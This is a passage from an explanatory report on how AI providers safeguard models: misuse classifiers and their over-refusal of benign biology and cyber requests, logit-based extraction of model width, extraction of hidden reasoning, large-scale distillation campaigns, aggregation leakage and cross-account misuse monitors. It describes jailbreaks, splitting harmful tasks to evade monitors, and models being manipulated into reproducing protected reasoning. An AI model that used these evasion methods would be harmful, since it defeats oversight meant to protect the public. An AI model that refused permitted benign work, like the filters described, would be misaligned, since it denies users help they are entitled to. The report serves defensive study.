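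Over-refusal has fallen by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of January 2025. In the paper's own comparison, however, the earlier filters refused 0.073% of production requests, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses somewhat more than the two designs before it. At 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals, and almost all of them would be mistaken if harm is as rare as in the example.

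Google DeepMind reached a similar design for Gemini. According to *Exstill* (2026), the probe passes about 8% of traffic to a language model, and the two together perform better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The hardest part was getting a probe that worked on short inputs to work on long ones.

Attackers can defeat all of these filters. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field, against either of the two-stage systems. But with considerable effort, experts outside the programme found some for the version with two separate classifiers. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. If a filter misses 5% of attempts at random, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. This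 is one reason to restrict accounts that keep setting off the filter, as OpenAI does.

### Filters on the frontier models of 2026

GPT-6 Astra has a two-stage filter for biology, chemistry and cyber security. Fast classifiers pick out conversations on these subjects, and a reasoning model then checks whether the answer falls into a forbidden class. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's activations. If they detect a possible problem, the system pauses the answer, runs a further check, and then resumes or blocks the answer. A user whose question causes a false alarm may therefore notice only a delay.

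The filters also block some dual-use help that the model's own training would allow, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Vetted organisations can apply for looser settings. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguarded model. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from about 1%.

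Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But if a filter flags a request to Fable, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said that it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A user whose harmless request is flagged gets a weaker answer rather than none, which may explain why Anthropic tolerated so many false alarms.

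The filters were still too broad in biology. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Users could expect far fewer switches on everyday questions, such as how to interpret a laboratory result. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, noted that dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. Virologists with legitimate questions therefore gained little.

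Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic adopted stricter cyber security filters after the US imposed export controls on Fable 5 in response to a method of bypassing its safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks this method in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other methods.

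For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, and accepted that its filters would block some benign work. The filters cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Training can involve the same tradeoff. On one set of cyber tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

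A check that only flags conversations can tolerate far more errors than one that blocks them. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude rate each conversation for possible misuse just after it has answered. On Fable 5, this picks up 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 100,000 false flags, far too many conversations to block. The ratings include a priority score, so human reviewers can start with the worst cases. The ratings come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but they have revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

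### Fixed output formats

An application that needs only a category or a number does not need to let the model write free text. It can check each finished output and reject any that is not in the required form, as the bank assistant described earlier does.

The software that runs the model can also use constrained decoding to prevent invalid outputs. Before choosing each token, the software determines which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of the rest to zero. If the only permitted codes are FEES, HOURS, PAYMENT and OTHER, an output that begins with "FE" can only become FEES.

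This protection does not depend on a classifier recognising harm. A format with *N* possible outputs can carry at most log₂ *N* bits in each answer. Choosing one of 40 topics and one of 200 countries gives 8,000 possible outputs, so each answer can carry about 13 bits, roughly as much as two or three freely chosen letters. Adding a "comments" field that accepts any text removes the limit, because a full set of harmful instructions would then be a valid output. Someone who asks enough questions can also combine the short answers, so a small format protects private records less well than it prevents dangerous instructions.

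A model restricted to a fixed format can still choose the wrong code, and constrained decoding forces it to if no permitted code fits the question. Without OTHER on the list, the widow who asks about standing orders might receive the branch's opening hours.

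## Limiting what the API returns besides the answer

A developer who uses constrained decoding could catch many wrong codes by checking the probability the model assigned to each one. Some APIs return these probabilities with the answer, and some also return other information. Developers use this additional output to test and fix their applications, but it can also help a competitor copy the model, so providers have been withdrawing some of it since 2023.

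### What the extras are for

Before choosing each token, a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities. An API can return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. If the bank's assistant gives FEES 52% and PAYMENT 46%, the developer can send the customer to a staff member instead of guessing. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Developers also need the probabilities to test calibration. The probabilities help with debugging too, because they show whether a change to the system prompt made a wrong answer much less likely or only slightly less likely.

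A token bias lets the developer add to or subtract from a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. A large negative bias stops the model from using that token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists other legitimate uses, such as keeping output to a fixed format and imitating the effect of further training without changing the model.

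An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so search tools use them to find the passages closest in meaning to a question. Someone who obtains an embedding can often reconstruct much of the text, so a company should guard stored embeddings as carefully as the original documents.

A reasoning trace can show a developer where an agent misread its instructions. High request limits are useful too, for example to a library that needs to send a million requests to summarize a million old newspaper pages.

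### How probabilities gave away a model's width

In March 2024, two research groups independently showed that token probabilities reveal a model's hidden dimension, or width, which providers had kept secret. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent the context just before it scores the possible next tokens. It is a rough guide to the size of the whole model.

The leak follows from the last step of the computation. The model multiplies its *d* internal numbers by a fixed table of weights *W*, which has one row for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each internal number:

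scores = *W* × internal numbers

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words computes two internal numbers for each prompt. Each word's score is a fixed combination of those two numbers.

| Word | How the model computes its score | Prompt A: (1, 0) | Prompt B: (0, 1) | Prompt C: (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | first number | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| dog | second number | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| fish | first plus second | 1 | 1 | 5 |
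| bird | twice the first minus the second | 2 | −1 | 4 |

The scores for prompt C are three times those for prompt A plus twice those for prompt B. The scores for every other prompt are also a mixture of those for A and B, because the model has only two numbers to vary. Four scores could vary in four independent ways, but these vary in only two, so an observer who sees enough complete lists can tell that the width is 2. In a real model, *v* might be 100,000 and *d* about 4,000, and the scores can vary in at most *d* independent ways. Converting scores to probabilities does not hide this, because the logarithms of the probabilities are the scores with the same constant added to each.

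Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also recovered the whole final table of weights for both, up to a mathematical transformation, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed was exact and asked them not to publish. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed that it was really 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the measurement up.

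Neither group came close to copying a model. Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer and saw no obvious way to extract the next. They thought that knowing this one layer had no immediate practical consequences. Finlayson and colleagues add that knowing a model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped returning probabilities for the tokens of the developer's own prompt in 2023.

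Every available defence has a drawback for honest developers. Removing token biases would stop the known attacks but also end the legitimate uses of those biases. Replacing them with a list of banned tokens would still let developers block unwanted words, which is the most common use, but not make finer adjustments. A provider could also refuse requests that both set a bias and ask for probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive and affect only developers who need both. Adding random noise to the scores would make them less useful to everyone. Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of biased requests for each prompt, but a provider would then have to pool records of all its users' queries, at some risk to their privacy.

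Finlayson and colleagues prefer to keep the probabilities available, because outsiders can use them to audit a provider. If the scores change but still vary in the same limited ways, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If those ways also change, it has probably retrained the whole model. A customer could thus detect an unannounced update, and an auditor could catch a company selling access to someone else's open model in breach of the model's licence.

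Protecting the width alone therefore seems a poor reason to withhold probabilities. A better reason, which Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge, is that complete lists of probabilities help people copy models and reconstruct hidden prompts. Even short lists can reveal information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest scores were enough to predict, better than chance, many details of an input that the question had not asked about. A developer who uses probabilities internally, as the bank does, need not pass them on to customers.

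### Why providers hide reasoning

When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning from users. One reason it gave was competitive advantage. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the reasoning to follow rules about what the model may say, and it did not want to show users text produced without that training.

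GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question left out the currents and battery types, but a model working towards such an answer might well write them down first. A user who could read the unfiltered trace would then see them. OpenAI warns in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) that extracting protected reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer.

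The other danger is that someone could copy the model through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A reasoning trace gives the student the steps to imitate as well as the final answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of this on coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on high-level summaries, even after some light reinforcement learning.

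This is the case for returning summaries, which tell the developer roughly what the model did without revealing the full trace. But withholding the trace is not enough, because the model may still have its earlier reasoning in context during later turns, and a caller can try to make it repeat the text. OpenAI's September report describes a campaign, which began in early July, in which the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning without breaking any encryption.

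O'Shei describes two checks that OpenAI has since added. A classifier scans the model's tool-call arguments for copied reasoning, and the API discards earlier reasoning if the caller edits a message that came before it. On OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Because of the second check, an honest developer who corrects a typo early in a long conversation also loses the reasoning that followed it.

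### Copying on an industrial scale

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) was the first detailed public account of large-scale copying through an API. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

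Later accusations involved much larger numbers. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) covers a June letter to US senators about Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026) summarises Anthropic's findings from September, when it also named Xiaomi and Zhipu.

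| Anthropic's disclosure | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, later reasoning traces |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, from 25,000 accounts | Claude's capabilities in general |
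| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | Reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

The two figures for Alibaba may overlap. Volume is also an imperfect measure of harm. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but some of its prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. This produces training data much like a reasoning trace, without access to the real one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

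Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, request data and signs of the infrastructure behind them, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), supported the accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory, which names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Chen and Zhang (2026) give the opposing view in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

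Tian is right that the technique is common, but the dispute is over whether it was permitted. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, explained that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the activity as a breach of their terms of service because its purpose was to train competing models. The American companies have an obvious commercial interest in stopping it. They also argue that it is a safety risk, because a copied model can have the original's dangerous capabilities without its filters or its training to refuse.

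### Rate limits and their weakness

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens an account can use in a given period. Providers need such limits to divide computing capacity among users, but the limits also slow attempts to copy a model by training a "student" model on its outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the student's capabilities depend partly on how many of those outputs its makers can collect.

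Limits on individual accounts do little against someone with thousands of accounts. The campaign that Anthropic reported in June used 25,000 accounts for 29 million exchanges, an average of 1,160 per account. Spread evenly over two months, that is about 19 a day, and a programmer working with Claude could easily send more. A limit low enough to stop the campaign would have made the product useless to ordinary customers.

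Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which is harmless on its own but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

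They also advise subtly altering the responses to suspected copiers to make the data less valuable. This could be worse for an honest user than a refusal, because the user may rely on a deliberately degraded answer without knowing it, instead of complaining or going elsewhere. A provider should therefore do this only where it has strong evidence against the account.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence of a reduction in harvested data of around 90 to 99 percent. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that Anthropic may still charge for a request it blocks. At 10 million requests a day, up to 10,000 could be wrongly blocked, and customers might have to pay for them.

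A copy trained on less data is not necessarily much worse. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, although a real competitor would keep training the student. When they added reinforcement learning, some defences that had looked effective failed. Data that current APIs readily return improved the student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. OpenAI found an advantage for exact traces, but it gave its students only light reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference. If so, hiding traces makes copying more expensive but does not prevent it, and a competitor with plenty of computing power will be affected least. Javaheri and colleagues think defences that consider many requests together could work better.

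### What each provider returns, and to whom

Developer documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2025 differed most on token probabilities.

| Provider | Token probabilities | Embeddings | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 likeliest tokens, but not when the model reasons first | Yes | Summary |
| Anthropic | None | No model of its own | Summary for its newer models |
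| Google | Likeliest tokens, on some models | Yes | Summary |

By mid-2026, all three had stopped displaying full reasoning in plain text. These features change often, so a developer who builds an application around one may have to rebuild it.

OpenAI tied some of these features to identity. In April 2025 it introduced organisation verification, which is separate from its access tiers for cyber security and biology. Someone from the organisation presents a government identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Developers needed verification to use some of the newest models and could also need it to get reasoning summaries from them.

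The check makes fraud harder, because anyone wanting 25,000 verified organisations within 90 days would need 25,000 identity documents. But it does not stop a verified reseller from passing on access, and NSA, CISA and FBI describe copiers who use resellers and share subscriptions between teams. It also means that an honest developer without an acceptable document has to debug an application with less information than a competitor gets. Anthropic has instead tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which copiers abused most often, so most ordinary customers are unaffected.

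### Checking a model whose reasoning is hidden

O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them to follow what an agent is doing. He accepts that traces are not always reliable, but says they often contain the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Without them, a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices. Outside researchers also complain that they cannot compare a model's written reasoning with what it then did.

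OpenAI defended hiding the traces in 2024 by arguing that if users could read them, it would have to train the model to keep them polite and safe, and the model might learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. OpenAI can still read the traces itself, and it gives some outsiders a role. For example, the GPT-6 Astra system card's chapter on how well monitoring works includes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute.

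This is a good argument for not training the traces to look acceptable, but a weaker one for withholding them from a customer who wants to know why an agent deleted the wrong folder. The customer has only a summary, which may omit the step that went wrong. Giving vetted auditors full traces, for one system and a limited time, would follow least privilege more closely than withholding them from everyone outside the company. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 by letting customers who needed the full reasoning of its Claude 4 models ask its sales team for access.

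Developers can make up for part of the loss by logging every tool call. For example, the log will show an agent's request to delete a folder, but not its planning for the deletion over the previous ten steps.

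## What many permitted answers reveal together

Output filters and tool logs deal with one answer or one action at a time. But a person can ask a series of questions whose answers are each acceptable but together reveal what the system is meant to withhold. Security researchers call this the aggregation problem. It affects an HR assistant that is allowed to report average salaries but not any one person's, and a general model that explains laboratory methods but won't help make a weapon.

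### The same problem in statistical databases

Database designers were working on this problem in the 1970s. *Secure Databases* (1979) describes it using two sets, the facts a user knows and the facts the user must not know. Each query adds to the first set, and security fails once the two overlap.

A statistical database, such as a census, gives out totals and averages but keeps individual records confidential. An obvious safeguard is to refuse any query that covers too few people. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), showed why this fails. Their example is an invented college with 12 employees, whose database answers only queries that cover between 2 and 10 people. Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, so the database refuses to give the total salary for that group. It does answer these two queries:

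- Total salary of all 5 women: $90,000
- Total salary of the 4 women who are not professors of computer science: $75,000

The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

Raising the minimum group size rarely helps. Denning and colleagues proved that a questioner can work out the answer to any refused query if some group includes at least twice the minimum number of people and leaves out at least that many. The 7 men in the college are such a group. The researchers concluded that severe size limits would make a database useless for statistics and still not protect the records.

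### A budget for answers

Differential privacy, a later method, adds random noise to answers to limit how much anyone can learn about one person from all of them. If two databases differ only in one person's record, the probability of any result may differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the database's owner chooses. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, and an ε of 1 allows about 2.7. A smaller ε requires more noise.

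The epsilons of successive answers add up, so the system can track their total. In OpenDP's *Lecture 7 Composition*, the system starts with a budget, subtracts the ε of each answer, and refuses any query whose ε exceeds what is left. With a budget of 1 and an ε of 0.1 per answer, an analyst gets ten answers. This works even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the last answer and, according to *DPolicy* (2025), even if an attacker has outside information. NIST notes that the U.S. Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy successfully.

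Honest analysts get less accurate answers, and eventually get none. If analysts might pool their results, they also have to share one budget, so each person's questions leave less of it for the others.

Differential privacy is hard to apply to dangerous knowledge in a model. It hides the effect of any single record, but a model learns from many texts how to grow a bacterium, and removing one of them would change little.

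### Leakage as a change in belief

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a measure of leakage that does apply to such knowledge. It compares how strongly an observer believes the forbidden answer before and after seeing the model's outputs:

leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

Suppose an observer is choosing among four possible answers and initially gives a 25% probability to the correct one, which the model must not reveal. If the model's outputs raise that probability to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15 using natural logarithms.

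| Belief before | Belief after | Log of the ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.12 | 0.11 |

An increase in belief from 10% to 90% is ninefold, and so is one from 0.1% to 0.9%, but someone who is 0.9% sure still knows almost nothing. Multiplying by p(after) accounts for this difference. An expert who was already 80% sure gains little, much as in the earlier estimates of marginal uplift. The measure also ignores growing confidence in wrong or harmless answers, which a standard measure of information would count.

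Glukhov and colleagues tested a 2024 model with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. They found that combining permitted answers leaked more information on average than a common jailbreaking method and set off filters less often.

### Adding up the leakage

A provider doesn't know in advance exactly what a model will write, so Glukhov and colleagues limit the expected leakage, which is an average over the possible outputs. They consider mechanisms that change or withhold a model's answers. A mechanism meets the limit ε if the expected leakage from one answer never exceeds ε, whatever the question and whichever prior belief the observer holds from a specified set. (This ε limits a different quantity from the one in differential privacy.) For *k* answers, they prove that:

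total expected leakage ≤ *k* × ε + dependency term

The dependency term measures how much each answer has in common with the earlier ones, beyond what the forbidden answer explains. It is zero if the answers are independent once the forbidden answer is known.

To see why the term is necessary, suppose the forbidden fact is a yes or a no. One answer gives the result of a fair coin toss. The other is "match" if the coin came up heads and the fact is yes, or tails and the fact is no, and "no match" otherwise. Either answer alone reveals nothing, so ε can be zero, but together they reveal the fact. All of the leakage is in the dependency term, and a filter that checked each answer separately would be right to pass both.

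A provider can't assume the dependency term is zero for a language model, because its answers on related subjects usually have a lot in common. The bound can also be too pessimistic, because a model that repeats itself increases the term without telling the observer anything new.

### Answering at random

Glukhov and colleagues illustrate their limit with a mechanism based on randomised response, a survey technique that protects people's privacy by adding chance to their replies. The system returns the model's real answer with probability *t*, and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank:

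*t* = ε ÷ largest expected leakage from one answer (or 1, if that is smaller)

Suppose a provider wants to limit total leakage to 0.5 over 10 independent answers, each of which could leak 1. Each answer may then leak at most 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05, so *t* is 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.05, and the system can answer only 5% of the time.

| Answers the limit has to cover | Leakage allowed for each | Share of requests answered |
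|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

If the model gives a real answer 5% of the time and a useless blank otherwise, an honest user gets 5% of the value of the unrestricted model. The limit also applies only to an average, so someone who asks ten questions still has a 40% chance of getting at least one real answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A provider would be unlikely to accept those odds if a single answer could enable a serious attack.

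The blanks also have to be random. An ordinary filter blocks an answer because of its content, so an observer can infer from the block that a guess was close.

### What any such guarantee costs

Random blanks are a crude mechanism, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on usefulness for every mechanism that meets ε. It concerns an honest user who wants the answer to some question of their own. What this user can learn from one response is at most the sum of three quantities:

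- ε itself
- the uncertainty about the honest question that would remain for someone who knew the forbidden answer
- what the response reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question

The bound uses whichever forbidden question and prior belief make this sum smallest, so the forbidden question closest to the user's own usually determines the bound. A vaccine researcher may need to know almost exactly what an attacker would. Knowing the attacker's answer would then leave little uncertainty about the researcher's, and the researcher can learn little more than ε unless the response also reveals a good deal about permitted answers. For someone asking about bread, the bound is so loose that it hardly matters, although it is only an upper limit and a badly designed mechanism could still ruin the answers. The users who lose most are therefore likely to be those whom filters already block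 by mistake most often.

### Where the assumptions fail

These results depend on assumptions that a real provider could not easily meet. To set a limit, the provider has to specify what observers might already believe, which differential privacy does not require. The provider rarely knows who is asking, and a permitted fact that is useless to a novice may be the last one somebody else needs.

The provider also has to know the largest leakage that any question could cause. It can't test every question, and it will set *t* too high if its testers miss the most revealing one. If it does find a very revealing question, it has to answer less often across everything the mechanism covers. It could limit the mechanism to questions related to the forbidden subject, but it would then need a classifier to recognise them, and the classifier would make mistakes.

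Finally, the composition theorem covers questions fixed in advance, whereas people usually choose their next question based on the last answer. The number of answers a person has received is also uncertain, because anyone can restart the count by opening a second account. The theorems are good evidence that safety and usefulness conflict, and that the conflict gets worse as answers accumulate, but they don't give a provider a number to put into its software.

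### The limits of least-privilege learning

Some researchers have hoped to apply least privilege inside machine learning. Before a model produces a result, it turns its input into a representation, a list of numbers much like an embedding. A phone could send a service the representation of a face instead of the photograph, and ideally the service would learn only what its task required. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, proved that this is impossible under conditions common in practice.

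Stadler and colleagues start from the result of the task, or label, such as whether the person in a photo is smiling. Anyone who uses the service has to reveal the label and whatever others can infer from it, which they call fundamental leakage. These inferences can be surprising. In their face data, for example, the label "attractive" was correlated with gender. They then asked whether a representation could be useful for the task and reveal nothing more than this.

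If no input completely rules out any label, a representation that helps predict the label always reveals at least as much about some other attribute. Suppose that guessing the most common label is right 50% of the time and that using the representation raises this to 90%, which is 1.8 times as often. Then there is some other attribute that an observer with both the representation and the label will guess correctly at least 1.8 times as often as an observer with only the label.

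The result doesn't hold for every task. If the label is a fixed function of the input, such as whether an invoice exceeds $1,000, the sender can compute the label and send nothing else.

Stadler and colleagues tested the theorem on about 13,000 face photographs, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the task. For every task, the representation's leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded its usefulness for the task. When they trained the model to hide the attribute that leaked most, another one leaked instead.

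The theorem applies less to chatbots than its title might suggest. It concerns which attributes of an input an observer can learn by seeing the input's representation, and the attribute that leaks may be an artificial one that nobody cares about. It doesn't cover observers who only read the model's answers, or knowledge stored in the weights, so it doesn't prove that a model able to teach biology must also reveal how to make a weapon. It also doesn't undermine access checks on files, because a file that never enters the context cannot leak from it.

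Suppose a company sends embeddings of staff complaints to an outside service, which sorts them by urgency. The company should not assume that the embeddings reveal only urgency. It could test whether they also reveal, for example, who is ill, but it can't test for everything. Sorting the complaints on its own computers and sending out only the urgency labels would be safer.

### Limits on each account

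Providers can't measure leakage directly, so they count suspicious requests. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* explains that the company sorts requests by risk and warns an organisation if it repeatedly reaches a high level. If this continues beyond a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

One person's questions could thus cut off everyone who uses an application. To avoid this, developers can attach a stable code identifying the user to every request, so that OpenAI can block only that user. But OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock a code, so a toxicologist blocked by mistake cannot regain access under the same code. The developer also has to send the same code separately to each of OpenAI's APIs and stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

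These counts do little to address aggregation because they include only requests that look risky on their own. Someone who combines permitted answers may never send such a request.

### Monitoring across conversations

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can detect when a series of individually harmless requests is leading to harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Where a user had split up a harmful task, the monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 at telling harmful conversations from benign ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But every monitor was poor at raising the alarm at the right time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. An earlier alarm may interrupt honest work, and a later one can't prevent harm such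 as data theft.

Attackers can also spread a task over several conversations or accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign against about thirty targets in which the attackers had given its coding agent small tasks that each seemed innocent. Anthropic found them by putting together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this as requests arrive:

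1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. Software groups the request with similar ones from other accounts.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic with 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. It caught 65.8% of campaigns while refusing 1.47% of benign conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same refusal rate caught 55%. With 10 benign conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and the ordinary one caught 75%. The advantage narrows as the share of benign traffic grows, and a large provider's share is probably much higher than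 in either test.

A refusal rate of 1.47% is also very high, roughly 29 times that of Anthropic's two-stage filter. Sending that many cases to human reviewers instead would overwhelm them. OpenAI reserves in-depth investigation for a limited subset of cases, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*. Brown and colleagues also count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so the attackers may have received several useful answers before the refusal. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that monitoring many conversations together reduces misuse, but attackers can often still get past it.

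### Linking accounts

Monitoring is easier if the provider knows which accounts belong together. Anthropic linked the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Banning such accounts has limited effect because the resellers behind them replace each banned account with a new one.

Attackers may also hide these links, leaving the provider with only the questions. Khilar (2026) studied this case in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* by adding 50 simulated accounts, all working to copy a model, to logs of real chats. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts whose questions were unusual when taken together caught straightforward campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none.

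However, the 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of those the monitor was watching. Khilar found no usable detector when the share was 2.5% or less, and 50 accounts out of 100,000 would be only 0.05%. Detection is hard because honest people also act alike, for example when hundreds of students ask about the same homework. The monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week. Customers who ran a standard mathematics test from 3 or 10 accounts, as they might when comparing models, set off one version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks. Such an alarm could justify an investigation but would be a poor reason to block anyone.

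Khilar's method did much better when it started with some known accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the full set, although this test also assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had an ideal threshold. A provider would therefore do best to start with payment and network records, then use the questions to find the remaining accounts. To compare questions, it must keep the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, which reduces everyone's privacy.

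Copying a model takes thousands of requests, which gives a monitor a lot of data to analyze. But someone piecing together one dangerous procedure may need only a few answers, and no monitor tested so far is likely to find those reliably among millions of ordinary ones. For the most severe harms, it therefore makes sense to withhold the few answers that would help an attacker most, even from people whose other questions look harmless. Specialists who need those answers for their work must then have another way to get them.

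## Verifying users and granting access by tier

Anthropic and OpenAI use access tiers to give specialists answers to requests that look like an attacker's. Each tier has its own entry requirements and permitted uses, and the company checks a customer's identity and work before admitting them.

### From structured access to differential access

The idea goes back to Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). AI developers had mostly debated whether to publish a model or keep it to themselves. Shevlane described a middle course, in which the developer keeps the model but lets other people use it. The developer must restrict what they can do with it and stop them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. Preventing this tampering is much easier when people use the model over a network, because users who never hold the weights can't retrain them. A network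 service can also apply different rules to different customers and withdraw access later, which is impossible with a file that people have already downloaded.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes similar rules for the most capable systems. Users would have to pass identity checks, their activity would be logged, and their access could be revoked, so that every use could be traced to someone accountable. It also sets a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however well vetted its users are.

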